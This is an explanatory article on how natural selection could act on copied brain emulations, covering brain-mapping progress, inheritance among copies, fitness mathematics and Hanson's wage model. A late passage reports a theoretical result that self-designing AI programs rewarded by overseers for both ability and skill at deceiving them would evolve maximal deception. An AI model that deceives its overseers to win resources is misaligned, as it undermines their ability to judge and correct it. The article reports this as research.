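# Natural selection among emulated minds

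## Emulated minds and what natural selection requires

An emulated mind, or emulation, is a software model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one. The basic plan is to scan a brain closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model that processes signals as those cells did. If this worked, the emulation would remember the person's childhood and could do the person's job. It would also be a file that anyone with the right hardware could copy. People would presumably copy some emulations more often than others, so natural selection could occur among them. After many rounds of copying, the population might be mostly the kinds of mind that leave many copies, with whatever values and mental habits those kinds happen to have.

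Calling something an emulation is a stronger claim than calling it a simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there was none.

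### One person, copied several times

If a bookkeeper called Ruth had her brain scanned with anything like present methods, the biological Ruth would not survive. Mapping a brain at the level of single connections destroys it, because technicians fix the tissue chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They would then have a stored description of her brain that they could load and run. This description is a saved state, a snapshot from which whoever holds it can start new copies.

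Suppose they start two copies on the same morning. Both remember being Ruth and agreeing to the scan. The first goes on keeping books for small shops. The second spends a year learning shipping insurance and turns out to be good at it. At the end of the year, her operator stores a second saved state that includes what she learned. An insurance firm then starts a hundred copies from that state. All hundred remember the training, though it took place only once.

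One of the hundred has a long contract to check before lunch, so she makes a copy of herself to do it. The copy, called a spur, reads for three hours, writes up what it found, and then ends or retires to a much slower speed that is cheaper to run. The Ruth who made it gets the write-up but has no memory of the reading.

All these copies and everything else descended from the original scan make up Ruth's clan. A lineage is any line of descent by copying, and it can be as large as the clan or much smaller. The insurance Ruths, for example, are a lineage within Ruth's clan. If the shops stop hiring and the operator shuts down the first bookkeeper, the insurance lineage will have gone from one of two running Ruths to all 101, leaving spurs aside. The bookkeeper's line is not necessarily extinct, though, because the first saved state may still be on a disk, and someone could start it again in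 forty years. Buried seeds and the resting eggs of water fleas can survive in a similar way, and the eggs can hatch after decades in lake mud.

The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that a human-scale model would need roughly 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion calculations a second. Copying the file is comparatively easy, but each additional Ruth also needs a machine of that size to run on, so copies will be cheap only if such machines become cheap.

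### How far the technology has come

An emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures show how unevenly the work has gone:

| | Neurons in the brain | Largest detailed wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | whole brain and nerve cord | tens of thousands at once |
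| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 120,000 neurons | about 1 million at once, in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully checked 104 neurons | small samples from patients |

Recording neural activity is the harder part. No method has recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. The nearest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These mostly measure calcium levels 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes. Sessions last minutes or hours, with the animal's head clamped.

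Brain mapping has moved faster. *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* (SciTechDaily, 2026) reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the wiring of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord in June 2026. A second consortium followed in September with the wiring of a male fly, which has 166,700 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026). Small fish are next, according to *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (Live Science, 2026). A mouse has 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human has more than a thousand times as many as a mouse.

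The most publicised result of 2026 was a model of a fruit fly. In March the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats, and the company's chief executive announced that they had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' later technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more modest achievement. A published model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. After each step, the software converts the activity of a few neurons into commands such as "turn" or "walk forward". These commands go to body controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The system largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

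Perhaps very little of the behaviour comes from the brain. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a three-line script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) tested a similar suspicion in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring of the 302-neuron worm to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate between them. The creature walked like a fly. Since worms have no legs, its gait is hardly evidence that the model captures how a worm's brain works. The same caution applies to any lifelike virtual animal with a trained translator between brain and body.

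Still, the fly's wiring does carry real information. The brain model that Eon borrowed made 164 testable predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming, and 91 per cent held up. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian review of the field in Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that figure and notes that a wiring map leaves out the strength of each connection, the way connections change with learning, the chemical signals that retune whole circuits, and differences between individuals. The model gives every neuron the same threshold and time constants because nobody can measure them cell by cell. These gaps are central to the question of selection, because two copies of a model that cannot learn would never come to differ through experience, and a model filled in with average values does not represent any particular individual.

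Size is a lesser obstacle. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a late 2025 supercomputer simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, at 1/120th of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. But they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the 2025 report's co-authors, recounts that project and still considers the first human emulation plausible within the next few decades. This is an informed guess, and it depends on funding that nobody has yet committed.

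### Three conditions, none of them about genes

Would selection apply to such things at all? The usual starting point is a short list by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
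3. Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. Their wording includes biological terms such as "physiology" but does not mention genes, and Lewontin stated explicitly that the mechanism of inheritance makes no difference. Offspring could resemble their parents through genes or through culture. He concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve".

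He gave an example of natural selection that came close to needing no organisms. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. One variant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, this variant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original type took 4.1 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute.

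Nor does anything have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. A clan of emulations that doubled faster than the rest would likewise gain share even while there was hardware to spare. (Robin Hanson's argument about wages adds scarcity to the picture, with consequences of its own.)

Ruth's clan easily meets the conditions. Its members differ in what they know, a new copy starts with nearly everything its source had, and an insurance firm wanted a hundred copies of one kind. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to the theory, because choice is one more cause of differences in reproduction. On this view, the clan meets the conditions even if the firm's choice of whom to copy counts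 as breeding. Godfrey-Smith also rejects the requirement that variation be random. Deliberate training can therefore supply the differences, though selection then explains less of the result than it would if they had arisen at random.

Godfrey-Smith also corrects Lewontin's third principle, arguing that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer helps by then. Similarly, a single year of high demand for insurance clerks could leave a population full of Ruths long after the demand had passed. An operator who shuts down half the emulations without copying any changes the proportions among those that remain, but on Godfrey-Smith's account such culling is only a part of evolution by natural selection, which also needs reproduction.

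### Replicators, interactors, fitness and drift

Richard Dawkins divided the living world into replicators, which pass on their structure through copies of themselves, and the "vehicles" that carry them, such as animal bodies. The philosopher David Hull thought Dawkins's replicators had two roles, making copies and affecting their own survival, and in 1980 he called anything in the second role an interactor. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an interactor as something that interacts directly with its environment, as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. A deer is an interactor, and its genes are replicators. Among emulations, the mental structure copied from Ruth's second saved state into a hundred new copies is a replicator, while the running Ruth who pleases or disappoints a client is an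 interactor. If the firm hires and copies only whole teams, the team is an interactor too.

Replicators are convenient here but not strictly required. Godfrey-Smith argues that for selection to occur, offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population, so selection can still occur when copying is imperfect or when copies change as they learn.

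Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves further copies in a given environment; if a firm can be expected to start two new insurance Ruths a month for each one running, and only one new bookkeeper, the insurance type is the fitter in that market. The word "rate" matters. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into exactly two offspring, one of them sooner than the other. Counting offspring shows no difference between them. To find one, let l(x) be the chance that an individual reaches age x and m(x) the number of offspring it has at that age. The factor λ by which the type multiplies in each unit of time is then the solution of

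1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x), summed over all ages x.

A type that splits at age 1 has λ = 2, and one that splits at age 2 has λ = √2, or about 1.41. If two clans each start with one emulation, and one needs a month of preparation before each split while the other needs two, then after ten months the first has 1,024 members and the second has 32. The faster clan has grown from half the population to 97 per cent of it. The formula assumes asexual reproduction, which suits emulations. It also assumes that rates stay constant, but the rates of a clan that earns its living by its skills would shift whenever demand for those skills changed.

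Selection is the part of a population's change that is due to differences in fitness, as when the insurance Ruths multiply because they do the work better. Random drift is the part due to chance. If an operator has four equally good emulations, two from each of two clans, but room for only two, and draws lots to choose them, there is a one in three chance that a whole clan disappears from the running population. Drift in this sense is different from value change with experience, in which one mind comes to care about different things as it lives and ages.

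### Where the idea came from

The economist Robin Hanson raised the subject in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, which considered what would happen to work and population if people learned to copy brains before they understood them well enough to write an artificial mind from scratch. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom asked more broadly whether unchecked evolution, among emulations or other kinds of life, could eliminate the kinds that people value. In 2010 Carl Shulman asked how competition and politics would change if some groups of related copies became what he called superorganisms, whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) explored what daily life would be like in a society of emulations, which he called "ems", including their cities, careers and marriages.

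## What a copy inherits and how copies come to differ

Besides their training, the hundred insurance Ruths all begin with Ruth's loyalty to an old employer and her low opinion of that employer's son. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes a new copy as having exactly its source's memories and mental habits, after which their experiences diverge. Shulman (2010) notes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a copy also starts with its source's motives and loyalties.

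A child inherits much less than a copy does, receiving half of each parent's genes and nothing that the parents learned. The child acquires skills and values later, through an upbringing that takes some twenty years and often fails to pass on what the parents hoped. Copies need no upbringing or professional training, as Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First*, so they can start work at once.

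Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life, plays little part in genetics but would be routine among emulations. A copy of Ruth inherits both her temperament and what she learned in her year of learning shipping insurance. It cannot inherit one without the other, so a firm that makes many copies of Ruth for her skill with contracts also copies her politics, her patience and her feelings about being copied, whether or not anyone at the firm has asked about them. In a sexual species, the reshuffling of genes would gradually separate such traits. Copying is asexual, so a value can spread simply because it belonged to somebody with a useful skill.

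Hanson argued that memes would have even less influence on how natural selection shapes values among emulated minds than among biological humans, because copying passes values from "parent" to "child" much more reliably. Memes here are ideas, including values, that people take from sources other than their parents, such as friends, teachers and books. They can spread even if the people who hold them have fewer children. Hanson doubted that this shields values from selection even in biological humans, because selection can act on the readiness to accept outsiders' values if that readiness runs in families.

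This is convincing for the values a copy starts with, but less so for what happens afterwards. A spur who runs for three hours has little time to adopt new values, but a copy who works among colleagues for twenty years has as much time as any human adult. Hanson concedes much of this in his later post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He writes that digital minds modeled on humans would take key norms from their culture, and he sees no reason why those norms should change from within at a very different rate, after adjusting for the faster pace of everything else. He still expects selection to be much stronger among such minds than among people today.

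### Copying errors

In biology, new variation begins with errors in copying. Emulations could avoid nearly all of them. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that operators could check several times that a copy is identical to the original before running it, and that error-correcting codes could make other errors negligible. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how long institutions could preserve a set of values, describes the simplest version of error correction, which is to store the data several times and take a majority vote on each bit. If errors occur independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially as the number of stored copies rises.

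Suppose Ruth's file takes up one petabyte, or eight million billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping (a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic). A single file would then contain about eight billion wrong bits. A majority vote among three files would leave about 24,000. With five files, the chance of even one wrong bit would be less than one in ten. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with far less storage.

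A similar method protects a running program. Engineers can divide the computation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common answer. The extra hardware needed per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. These methods assume that the data are digital and that errors are independent. A fire in a data centre causes errors that are not independent, but people would notice it, and they can keep other copies elsewhere.

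Error correction guarantees that a computer stores and runs the program correctly, but it doesn't stop the mind from learning and perhaps changing its values as a result. Bostrom notes that new variants could arise without any copying error as individuals mature and encounter new ideas, as enhanced abilities combine unpredictably with old ones, or as people recombine modules from different minds. Preventing all of this might require a static society that bans experiment, enhancement and social reorganisation, which he considers undesirable in itself. Such bans might also come too late, because the original population could already include people eager to multiply.

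### Who is scanned first

Emulations differ at first because the volunteers in that original population differed. Every copy in a clan inherits all of its volunteer's traits, whether they came from genes, upbringing or career.

Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later scans to be of younger people who are better able to learn. In 1994 he also suggested that many of the first might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival, because permission to dissect and experiment on their brains might be easier to get. Neither group would be representative of humanity, since the living volunteers would all have agreed to a scan that destroys the brain and the cryonics patients would all have paid for a very small chance of revival.

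The first few emulations might also be hard to displace. Hanson wrote that they would have a strong lead if scanning a brain costs far more than copying an emulation, or if hardware is already so cheap that the first emulations run very fast. They would build up experience and a reputation before any rival arrived, and billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all the jobs. Since computers keep getting cheaper, he thought that delaying the technology would increase this lead. His book describes a less extreme concentration, with most wages going to about a thousand clans. It also predicts that employers will come to prefer scans of the young, which would reduce the founders' lead.

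Selection among the founders can go no further than the most extreme of them. Hanson argued that once copies of those few dominate, values can evolve further only as fast as they change with age or adapt to extreme circumstances. He expected lenders to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values". Copies would inherit pliability too, so a clan that had it would keep producing more variety for selection to act on.

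### How copies of one person come to differ

Two copies of Ruth begin to diverge as soon as they run. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, people's values shift with bodily conditions such as hunger, with social pressure, and with new facts and arguments. At least the last two would affect emulations much as they affect anyone. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. These differences are heritable only if somebody makes the next copies from the changed mind. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive themselves at least every five minutes of subjective time, so there would be many changed minds to copy.

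Bostrom notes that emulations have no bodies to wear out, but Hanson argues that their minds would still age, because brains, like other complex systems that adapt to a particular environment, become inflexible with experience. He guesses that emulations would stop being competitive within a few centuries of experienced time. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed a mind that old. He also expects that, well before then, older emulations would be more trusting, conscientious and agreeable than younger ones, and would prefer peace to excitement.

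A copy inherits its original's age along with everything else. A copy of a sixty-year-old starts at sixty, with a sixty-year-old's outlook and whatever flexibility remains, whereas a baby starts at zero however old its parents are. If each new copy is made from the latest state of the last one, each starts older than the one before.

People could also alter the brain software deliberately. Shulman suggests changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. He expects that most would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but that a few might make it more productive, and experimenters could delete the failures and try again. Hanson had imagined similar experiments, including the equivalent of torture, in which the experimenter starts each trial from the same state. He did not advocate this, but thought someone would do it if it worked. Neither method requires much understanding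 of the brain. Trials would still take time, because a change in what someone cares about may not show until they have lived with it for a while.

A lasting alteration to the file passes to every copy, but the effect of a simulated drug passes on only to the extent that it remains in the saved state. Some alterations, unlike Ruth's memories, could also be transferred from one clan to another. Shulman distinguishes methods that depend on the peculiarities of one brain from those that would also work on unrelated emulations. People disagree about how much alteration would matter. Hanson assumes in his book that brains are too complex for more than a limited set of tweaks, and in the chapter *Variations* he predicts an initial burst of discoveries followed by slow growth that perhaps adds little value.

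Finally, copies might want to be different from one another. In his essay, Hanson asserts, without citing a study, that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart. He infers that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be distinctive, in values as well as habits. In his later book, emulations are secure in their clan identity and focus on identifying with a particular job and team, which would produce differences with less rivalry. All the copies inherit the wish to be distinctive, but one copy's way of standing out is inherited only by copies made from a later snapshot of it, and even they may not keep it. If one Ruth takes up gardening to stand out, ten copies of her will all be gardeners and will each need some other way to stand out.

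### What happens when every copy starts from the same file

Suppose the insurance firm starts a hundred Ruths from the second saved state every morning and ends them every evening. Together they work 36,500 days in a year. Some find better ways of reading a contract, and some decide that they dislike insurance. The hundred Ruths who start work on the first morning of the next year have none of these changes, because they start from the same saved state as the first hundred.

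These Ruths vary widely, but none of the variation is heritable. Tomorrow's copies will be no more like today's best worker than like today's worst, so the firm cannot change the population by favoring some of the hundred over others. Similarly, changes in an animal's body cells die with the body, and only changes in the cells that produce eggs and sperm can reach the next generation. The saved state corresponds to those reproductive cells. Shulman envisions some groups using such resets deliberately to keep their members loyal.

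Later copies inherit a change when someone chooses a new snapshot that contains it. In Shulman's scheme, experimenters train thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them, and use the best performers to build the template for the next generation. Hanson likewise expects employers to want workers whose productivity varies little but trainees whose productivity varies a lot, since only the best trainee needs to be copied. He also expects spurs to do most of the work, at a half or a third of the cost, while giving up the chance to learn from it. Most experience would then not be passed on to later copies, and a small number of training courses would shape almost everyone.

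Testing favours whatever the examiners measure. Suppose they test a thousand trainees and copy the one who drafts the most accurate contracts. Part of her lead may be luck on the day, which her copies will not inherit, but all of them will start with any dislike of clients she picked up during training.

Ageing limits how long this can go on. If each snapshot comes after another year of training, fifty snapshots add fifty years to the line's age. On Hanson's figures, a line could accumulate experience for perhaps a few centuries before it became uncompetitive and its operators had to return to a younger saved state. That younger Ruth would have none of the later Ruths' memories, but they could teach her or leave her notes, as human parents do. Ideas would have a larger role than in the 1994 argument, because teaching would be the only way to pass on experience beyond the age limit.

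### Random and directed change

Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they would help the organism, whereas somebody chooses training and software changes hoping for a particular result. Godfrey-Smith's account, described earlier, allows selection to work on both kinds of variation. But the source of the variation can greatly affect how fast and in what direction a population changes.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, put numbers on the difference in speed, with AI systems in mind. In their model, asexual individuals choose between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone who chose it and the other leaves no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing an action, f, equals the probability p that the action succeeds. Otherwise, its expected logarithmic growth per generation falls short by

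R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The environment then shifts so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour, and the rest are still adapted to the old odds. Lo and Zhao compared three ways of catching up. In the first, behaviour is fixed and only selection operates. The second adds inherited learning, which closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the right behaviour in each generation. The third also lets individuals try variants of their behaviour and keep the best, with each variant closing a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. The table gives the average number of generations each took to reduce the population's loss to a given share of its initial level.

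| Loss remaining | Selection only | With inherited learning | With learning and one variant | With learning and ten variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Selection alone is slow here mainly because the fit type is rare at first. Each tenfold drop in its starting share adds about 28 generations. If nobody has the right behaviour at the start, selection cannot produce it, because the model has no mutation. Inherited learning avoids this wait, because the badly adapted majority can improve instead of being replaced.

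The learning rate in the model combines how much an individual learns with how much of that passes to offspring. For emulations, the share passed on is nearly all or nothing, because a copy inherits everything learned if it starts from the latest state and none of it if it starts from an old snapshot. An operator could move a clan from one column to another by loading a different file. The model favours directed change, though, because every variant moves behaviour in the right direction, whereas Shulman expects most alterations to an emulated brain to do harm.

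Lo and Zhao also considered an evaluator with the wrong target. The learners converge on that target as fast as they would on the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the population if some lineage has kept the right behaviour, but it works slowly when the error is small. By their formula, if the evaluator aimed at 0.65 instead of 0.60, the population's remaining loss would eventually halve about every 64 generations, compared with about every four under selection alone. An examiner who slightly overvalues speed in trainee Ruths could cause a similarly lasting mistake.

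### A theory of programs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks a more basic question: does fitness have to rise at all when change is directed? He begins with the Price equation, a standard result that divides the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

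Here f is fitness, f̄ is its average, and z′ is the expected trait value among a parent's offspring. The covariance measures selection. The second term measures how offspring differ from their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. If offspring are exact copies, this term is zero, and taking fitness as the trait gives a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness.

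Suppose half of a population doubles in each generation and the other half only replaces itself. Average fitness is 1.5, and with exact copying it rises to 1.67 in the next generation. But if every copy also loses 0.2 in fitness through ageing or bad training, the average falls to 1.47, even though selection favoured the half that doubles.

Standard models treat mutation as random, small and roughly reversible. Harris instead uses a branching tree in which each program designs its successors and the population never returns to an earlier design. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Without further assumptions, fitness can fall indefinitely, for example if every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself.

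Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. When two lines have different exponents, the one with the higher exponent eventually takes over, even if it started badly. A young Ruth who earns little but can still learn might have a higher exponent than an expert Ruth. A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's.

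Harris then shows that average fitness converges on the highest value the tree can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that only ever makes exact copies of itself. This happens because the locked copies preserve each gain while other lines produce new variants. A weaker condition, a fixed chance of offspring at least as fit as the parent, guarantees only a minimum for long-run average growth.

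Emulations could easily meet the locking condition, since a saved state is a locked copy for as long as someone keeps starting copies from it. An upper limit on fitness is also plausible, because every copy needs hardware and factories can build it only so fast. Harris's other assumptions fit emulations less well. He gives each program a fixed fitness, but the demand for one more insurance Ruth depends on how many there already are. He leaves out communication, strategy and the merging of designs, but clans could bargain and exchange alterations. His programs can also design successors very different from themselves, while Ruth's copies start out identical to her. Until people alter brain software on a large scale, emulations might follow Fisher's theorem more closely than Harris's tree.

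He shows that if the people who hand out computing power reward both real ability and skill at deceiving them, and the two contributions to fitness add together and evolve independently, then evolution drives both to their maximum under the locking condition. Independence is doubtful for emulations, because a scanned person's ability and honesty depend on the same brain, and a change meant to improve one could easily disturb the other.

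## How paid copying produces selection

Every additional emulation needs a machine that somebody has to pay for. Robin Hanson derives selection from this fact in a 1994 essay. If copies have to cover their own costs, the people who multiply will be those whose copies can live on market wages, and each round of copying lowers those wages.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson begins with an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start without her job, her spouse or her paintings, all of which she would keep. Hanson supposes that she agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living.

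If wages are well above that minimum, a copy could borrow the money for her hardware, repay it from her earnings and still be glad to exist, so the offer need not be a gift. Each lawyer therefore has a lowest expected income at which she will make copies, and she will keep making them until the wage falls to that level, unless someone stops her. The level would be lower for a lawyer who enjoys the company of her copies and higher for one who dislikes the competition.

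Suppose running an emulation costs $100 a month, loan payments included, and contract lawyers earn $1,000 a month. Three equally good emulated lawyers will copy themselves only if each copy earns at least $600, $300 and $120 a month, respectively. At first all three make copies, which compete for the same contracts and push the wage down. When it falls below $600, the first lawyer stops making copies and her existing ones start leaving the trade. Below $300, the same happens with the second. The third keeps making copies until the wage is close to $120. By then there are far more contract lawyers than at the start, and nearly all of them are copies of the third lawyer.

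Many emulations might refuse to think like this. Hanson claims that a few are enough, because those few can be copied to supply as many lawyers as clients will hire. The lawyer who wins the work doesn't have to be the one who asks for the lowest wage, because what matters is pay per unit of work. A lawyer who needs $200 a month and checks 20 contracts in that time costs $10 a contract, while one who needs $120 and checks 10 costs $12.

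Humans would keep their jobs a little longer in trades where no emulation has any training. An emulation would borrow to learn such a trade if the wage exceeded the minimum she would accept plus the cost of learning. Hanson expected delays in this training because people learn most jobs by working beside others, and the first co-workers would be humans, who work at human speed. He also thought programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did, because early emulations would lack good bodies.

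### How far wages fall

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a formula for the wage in each type of job. In symbols it is

wage = H + T/N + m,

where H is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, N is the number of copies who share that training, and m is whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. Training that costs $1 million adds $1,000 to the cost of each copy if there are a thousand of them, and $1 if there are a million. A lineage that already sells many copies can therefore charge less than a newcomer with the same abilities.

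With cheap training and real competition, wages end up close to subsistence, the level that just covers the hardware, energy and other costs of running an emulation. When the reviewer Peter McCluskey asked whether "close" meant 1 per cent above subsistence or 50 per cent, Hanson apparently replied that he would guess 10 per cent, varying between individuals.

The gap between pay and cost can close through rising costs as well as falling wages because, as Shulman points out, people who want to run more copies also bid up the price of computing hardware. The outcome depends partly on which other inputs are scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which is about machines that can do all human work, gives the usual condition: wages fall to the bare cost of sustaining labour if some essential input is scarce and investment cannot quickly supply more of it.

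Wages would be unusually equal as well as low. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan reprinted on Econlib, *The Age of Em* explains that talented people earn more today because they are rare, but copying can make the best emulated lawyer as common as the best emulated janitor. Most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy would disappear, and employers would hire relatively more lawyers. A talent that now brings a higher salary would therefore bring more copies instead.

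### Why the most eager copiers lose

Hanson expects only short-term selection to favour whoever makes the most copies. Copies cost money, so over many rounds selection favours the lineage that earns the best long-term return on all its spending, including copies, training and rest.

Suppose two lineages each start with enough money to run 100 copies. The first spends it all on copies, who crowd into the same jobs and earn a return of 5 per cent a month. The second makes only 50 copies, spends the other half of its money on training them, and earns 20 per cent a month. Each lineage reinvests everything in the same way it spent its starting money. The first has more members for the first five months, but after two years it has about 320 and the second has nearly 4,000.

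Lineages that are shy of copying lose too, because they leave profitable jobs to others. Hanson therefore doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. He expects them to give up "frills", his word for consumption that adds too little to long-term productivity. A holiday that pays for itself in better work would survive. (What else would survive is a question about the values that selection favours.)

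### How fast a lineage can take over

The standard description of such a change is the replicator equation. If p is a type's share of the population, f its fitness and f̄ the average fitness of everyone, then

rate of change of p = p(f − f̄).

A type with above-average fitness gains share, but slowly while it is rare, because p multiplies the whole expression. When copying happens in rounds, the equivalent rule is that each type's new share equals its old share times w/w̄. Here w is the number of copies each member leaves per round, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average of w.

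A lineage that starts at 1 per cent of the population and multiplies 10 per cent more than its rivals in every round will make up half the population after about 48 rounds. The ratio of its members to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round, so it reaches 1 to 1 when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

| Rounds of copying | Share of the population |
|---|---|
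| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 3% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 36 | 24% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 72 | 91% |

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that the emulation economy would double about every month and that the era might last a year or two. His earlier paper *Brain emulation economies* (2015) explains why growth would be so fast. Factories today can make machines quickly, but the supply of skilled workers grows slowly, so each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. Emulations would remove this limit because factories could also make the hardware for more workers.

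If one round of copying takes as long as one doubling of the economy, the era has only 12 to 24 rounds. A lineage with a 10 per cent edge would grow from 1 per cent of the population to between 3 and 9 per cent by the end of the era. To reach half the population, it would need an edge of about 21 per cent if there were 24 rounds, or about 47 per cent if there were 12. On these figures, it isn't obvious that Hanson's era lasts long enough for the selection he describes.

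If firms reassign old machines as well as filling the new ones that growth adds, a round can be much shorter than a month. If spurs do most of the work, as Hanson expects, a machine might need a new occupant several times a day. The lineage in the table would reach half the population in eleven months with one round a week, or seven weeks with one round a day. A reassignment counts as a round only if the firm makes a new choice instead of restarting the same saved state.

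The edge could also be much larger than 10 per cent, because if clients can tell that a lawyer who is 10 per cent cheaper is as good as the others, they might give her all the work. Suppose one lawyer in a hundred belongs to the cheapest lineage, and the number of machines doubles in a month. If her copies get all the new machines, they will fill 101 places out of 200 without anyone else losing a place. Real clients would switch more slowly, because they would need time to find out who is good and some would stay with lawyers they knew. Shulman still thinks that under intense competition even a modest productivity advantage could let a new lineage outbid the others for hardware until the others could no longer afford to run.

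### Choosing whom to scan

Much of the selection could happen before anyone makes a copy. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at a futurist conference, Hanson (2012) expected profit-seeking firms to scan the cleverest and most conscientious people and those best suited to the new conditions. He guessed that most emulations might come from about 300 people out of seven billion.

On a single normally distributed trait, the top 1,000 of 7 billion people all lie more than about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean. On a test with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, like an IQ test, the lowest of them would score about 177. The threshold for the top 300 is only slightly higher, at about 5.4 standard deviations.

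No firm could test everybody, and most people would presumably decline a scan that destroys the brain. A firm might instead scan the best ten of 10,000 volunteers. If the volunteers are typical of humanity in the trait, the threshold is about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, or a score of 146. This is still strong selection. A trait that one person in a thousand has would need about 72 rounds of copying with a 10 per cent edge to reach half the population, whereas if a firm scans only people who have the trait, all of its emulations have it from the start.

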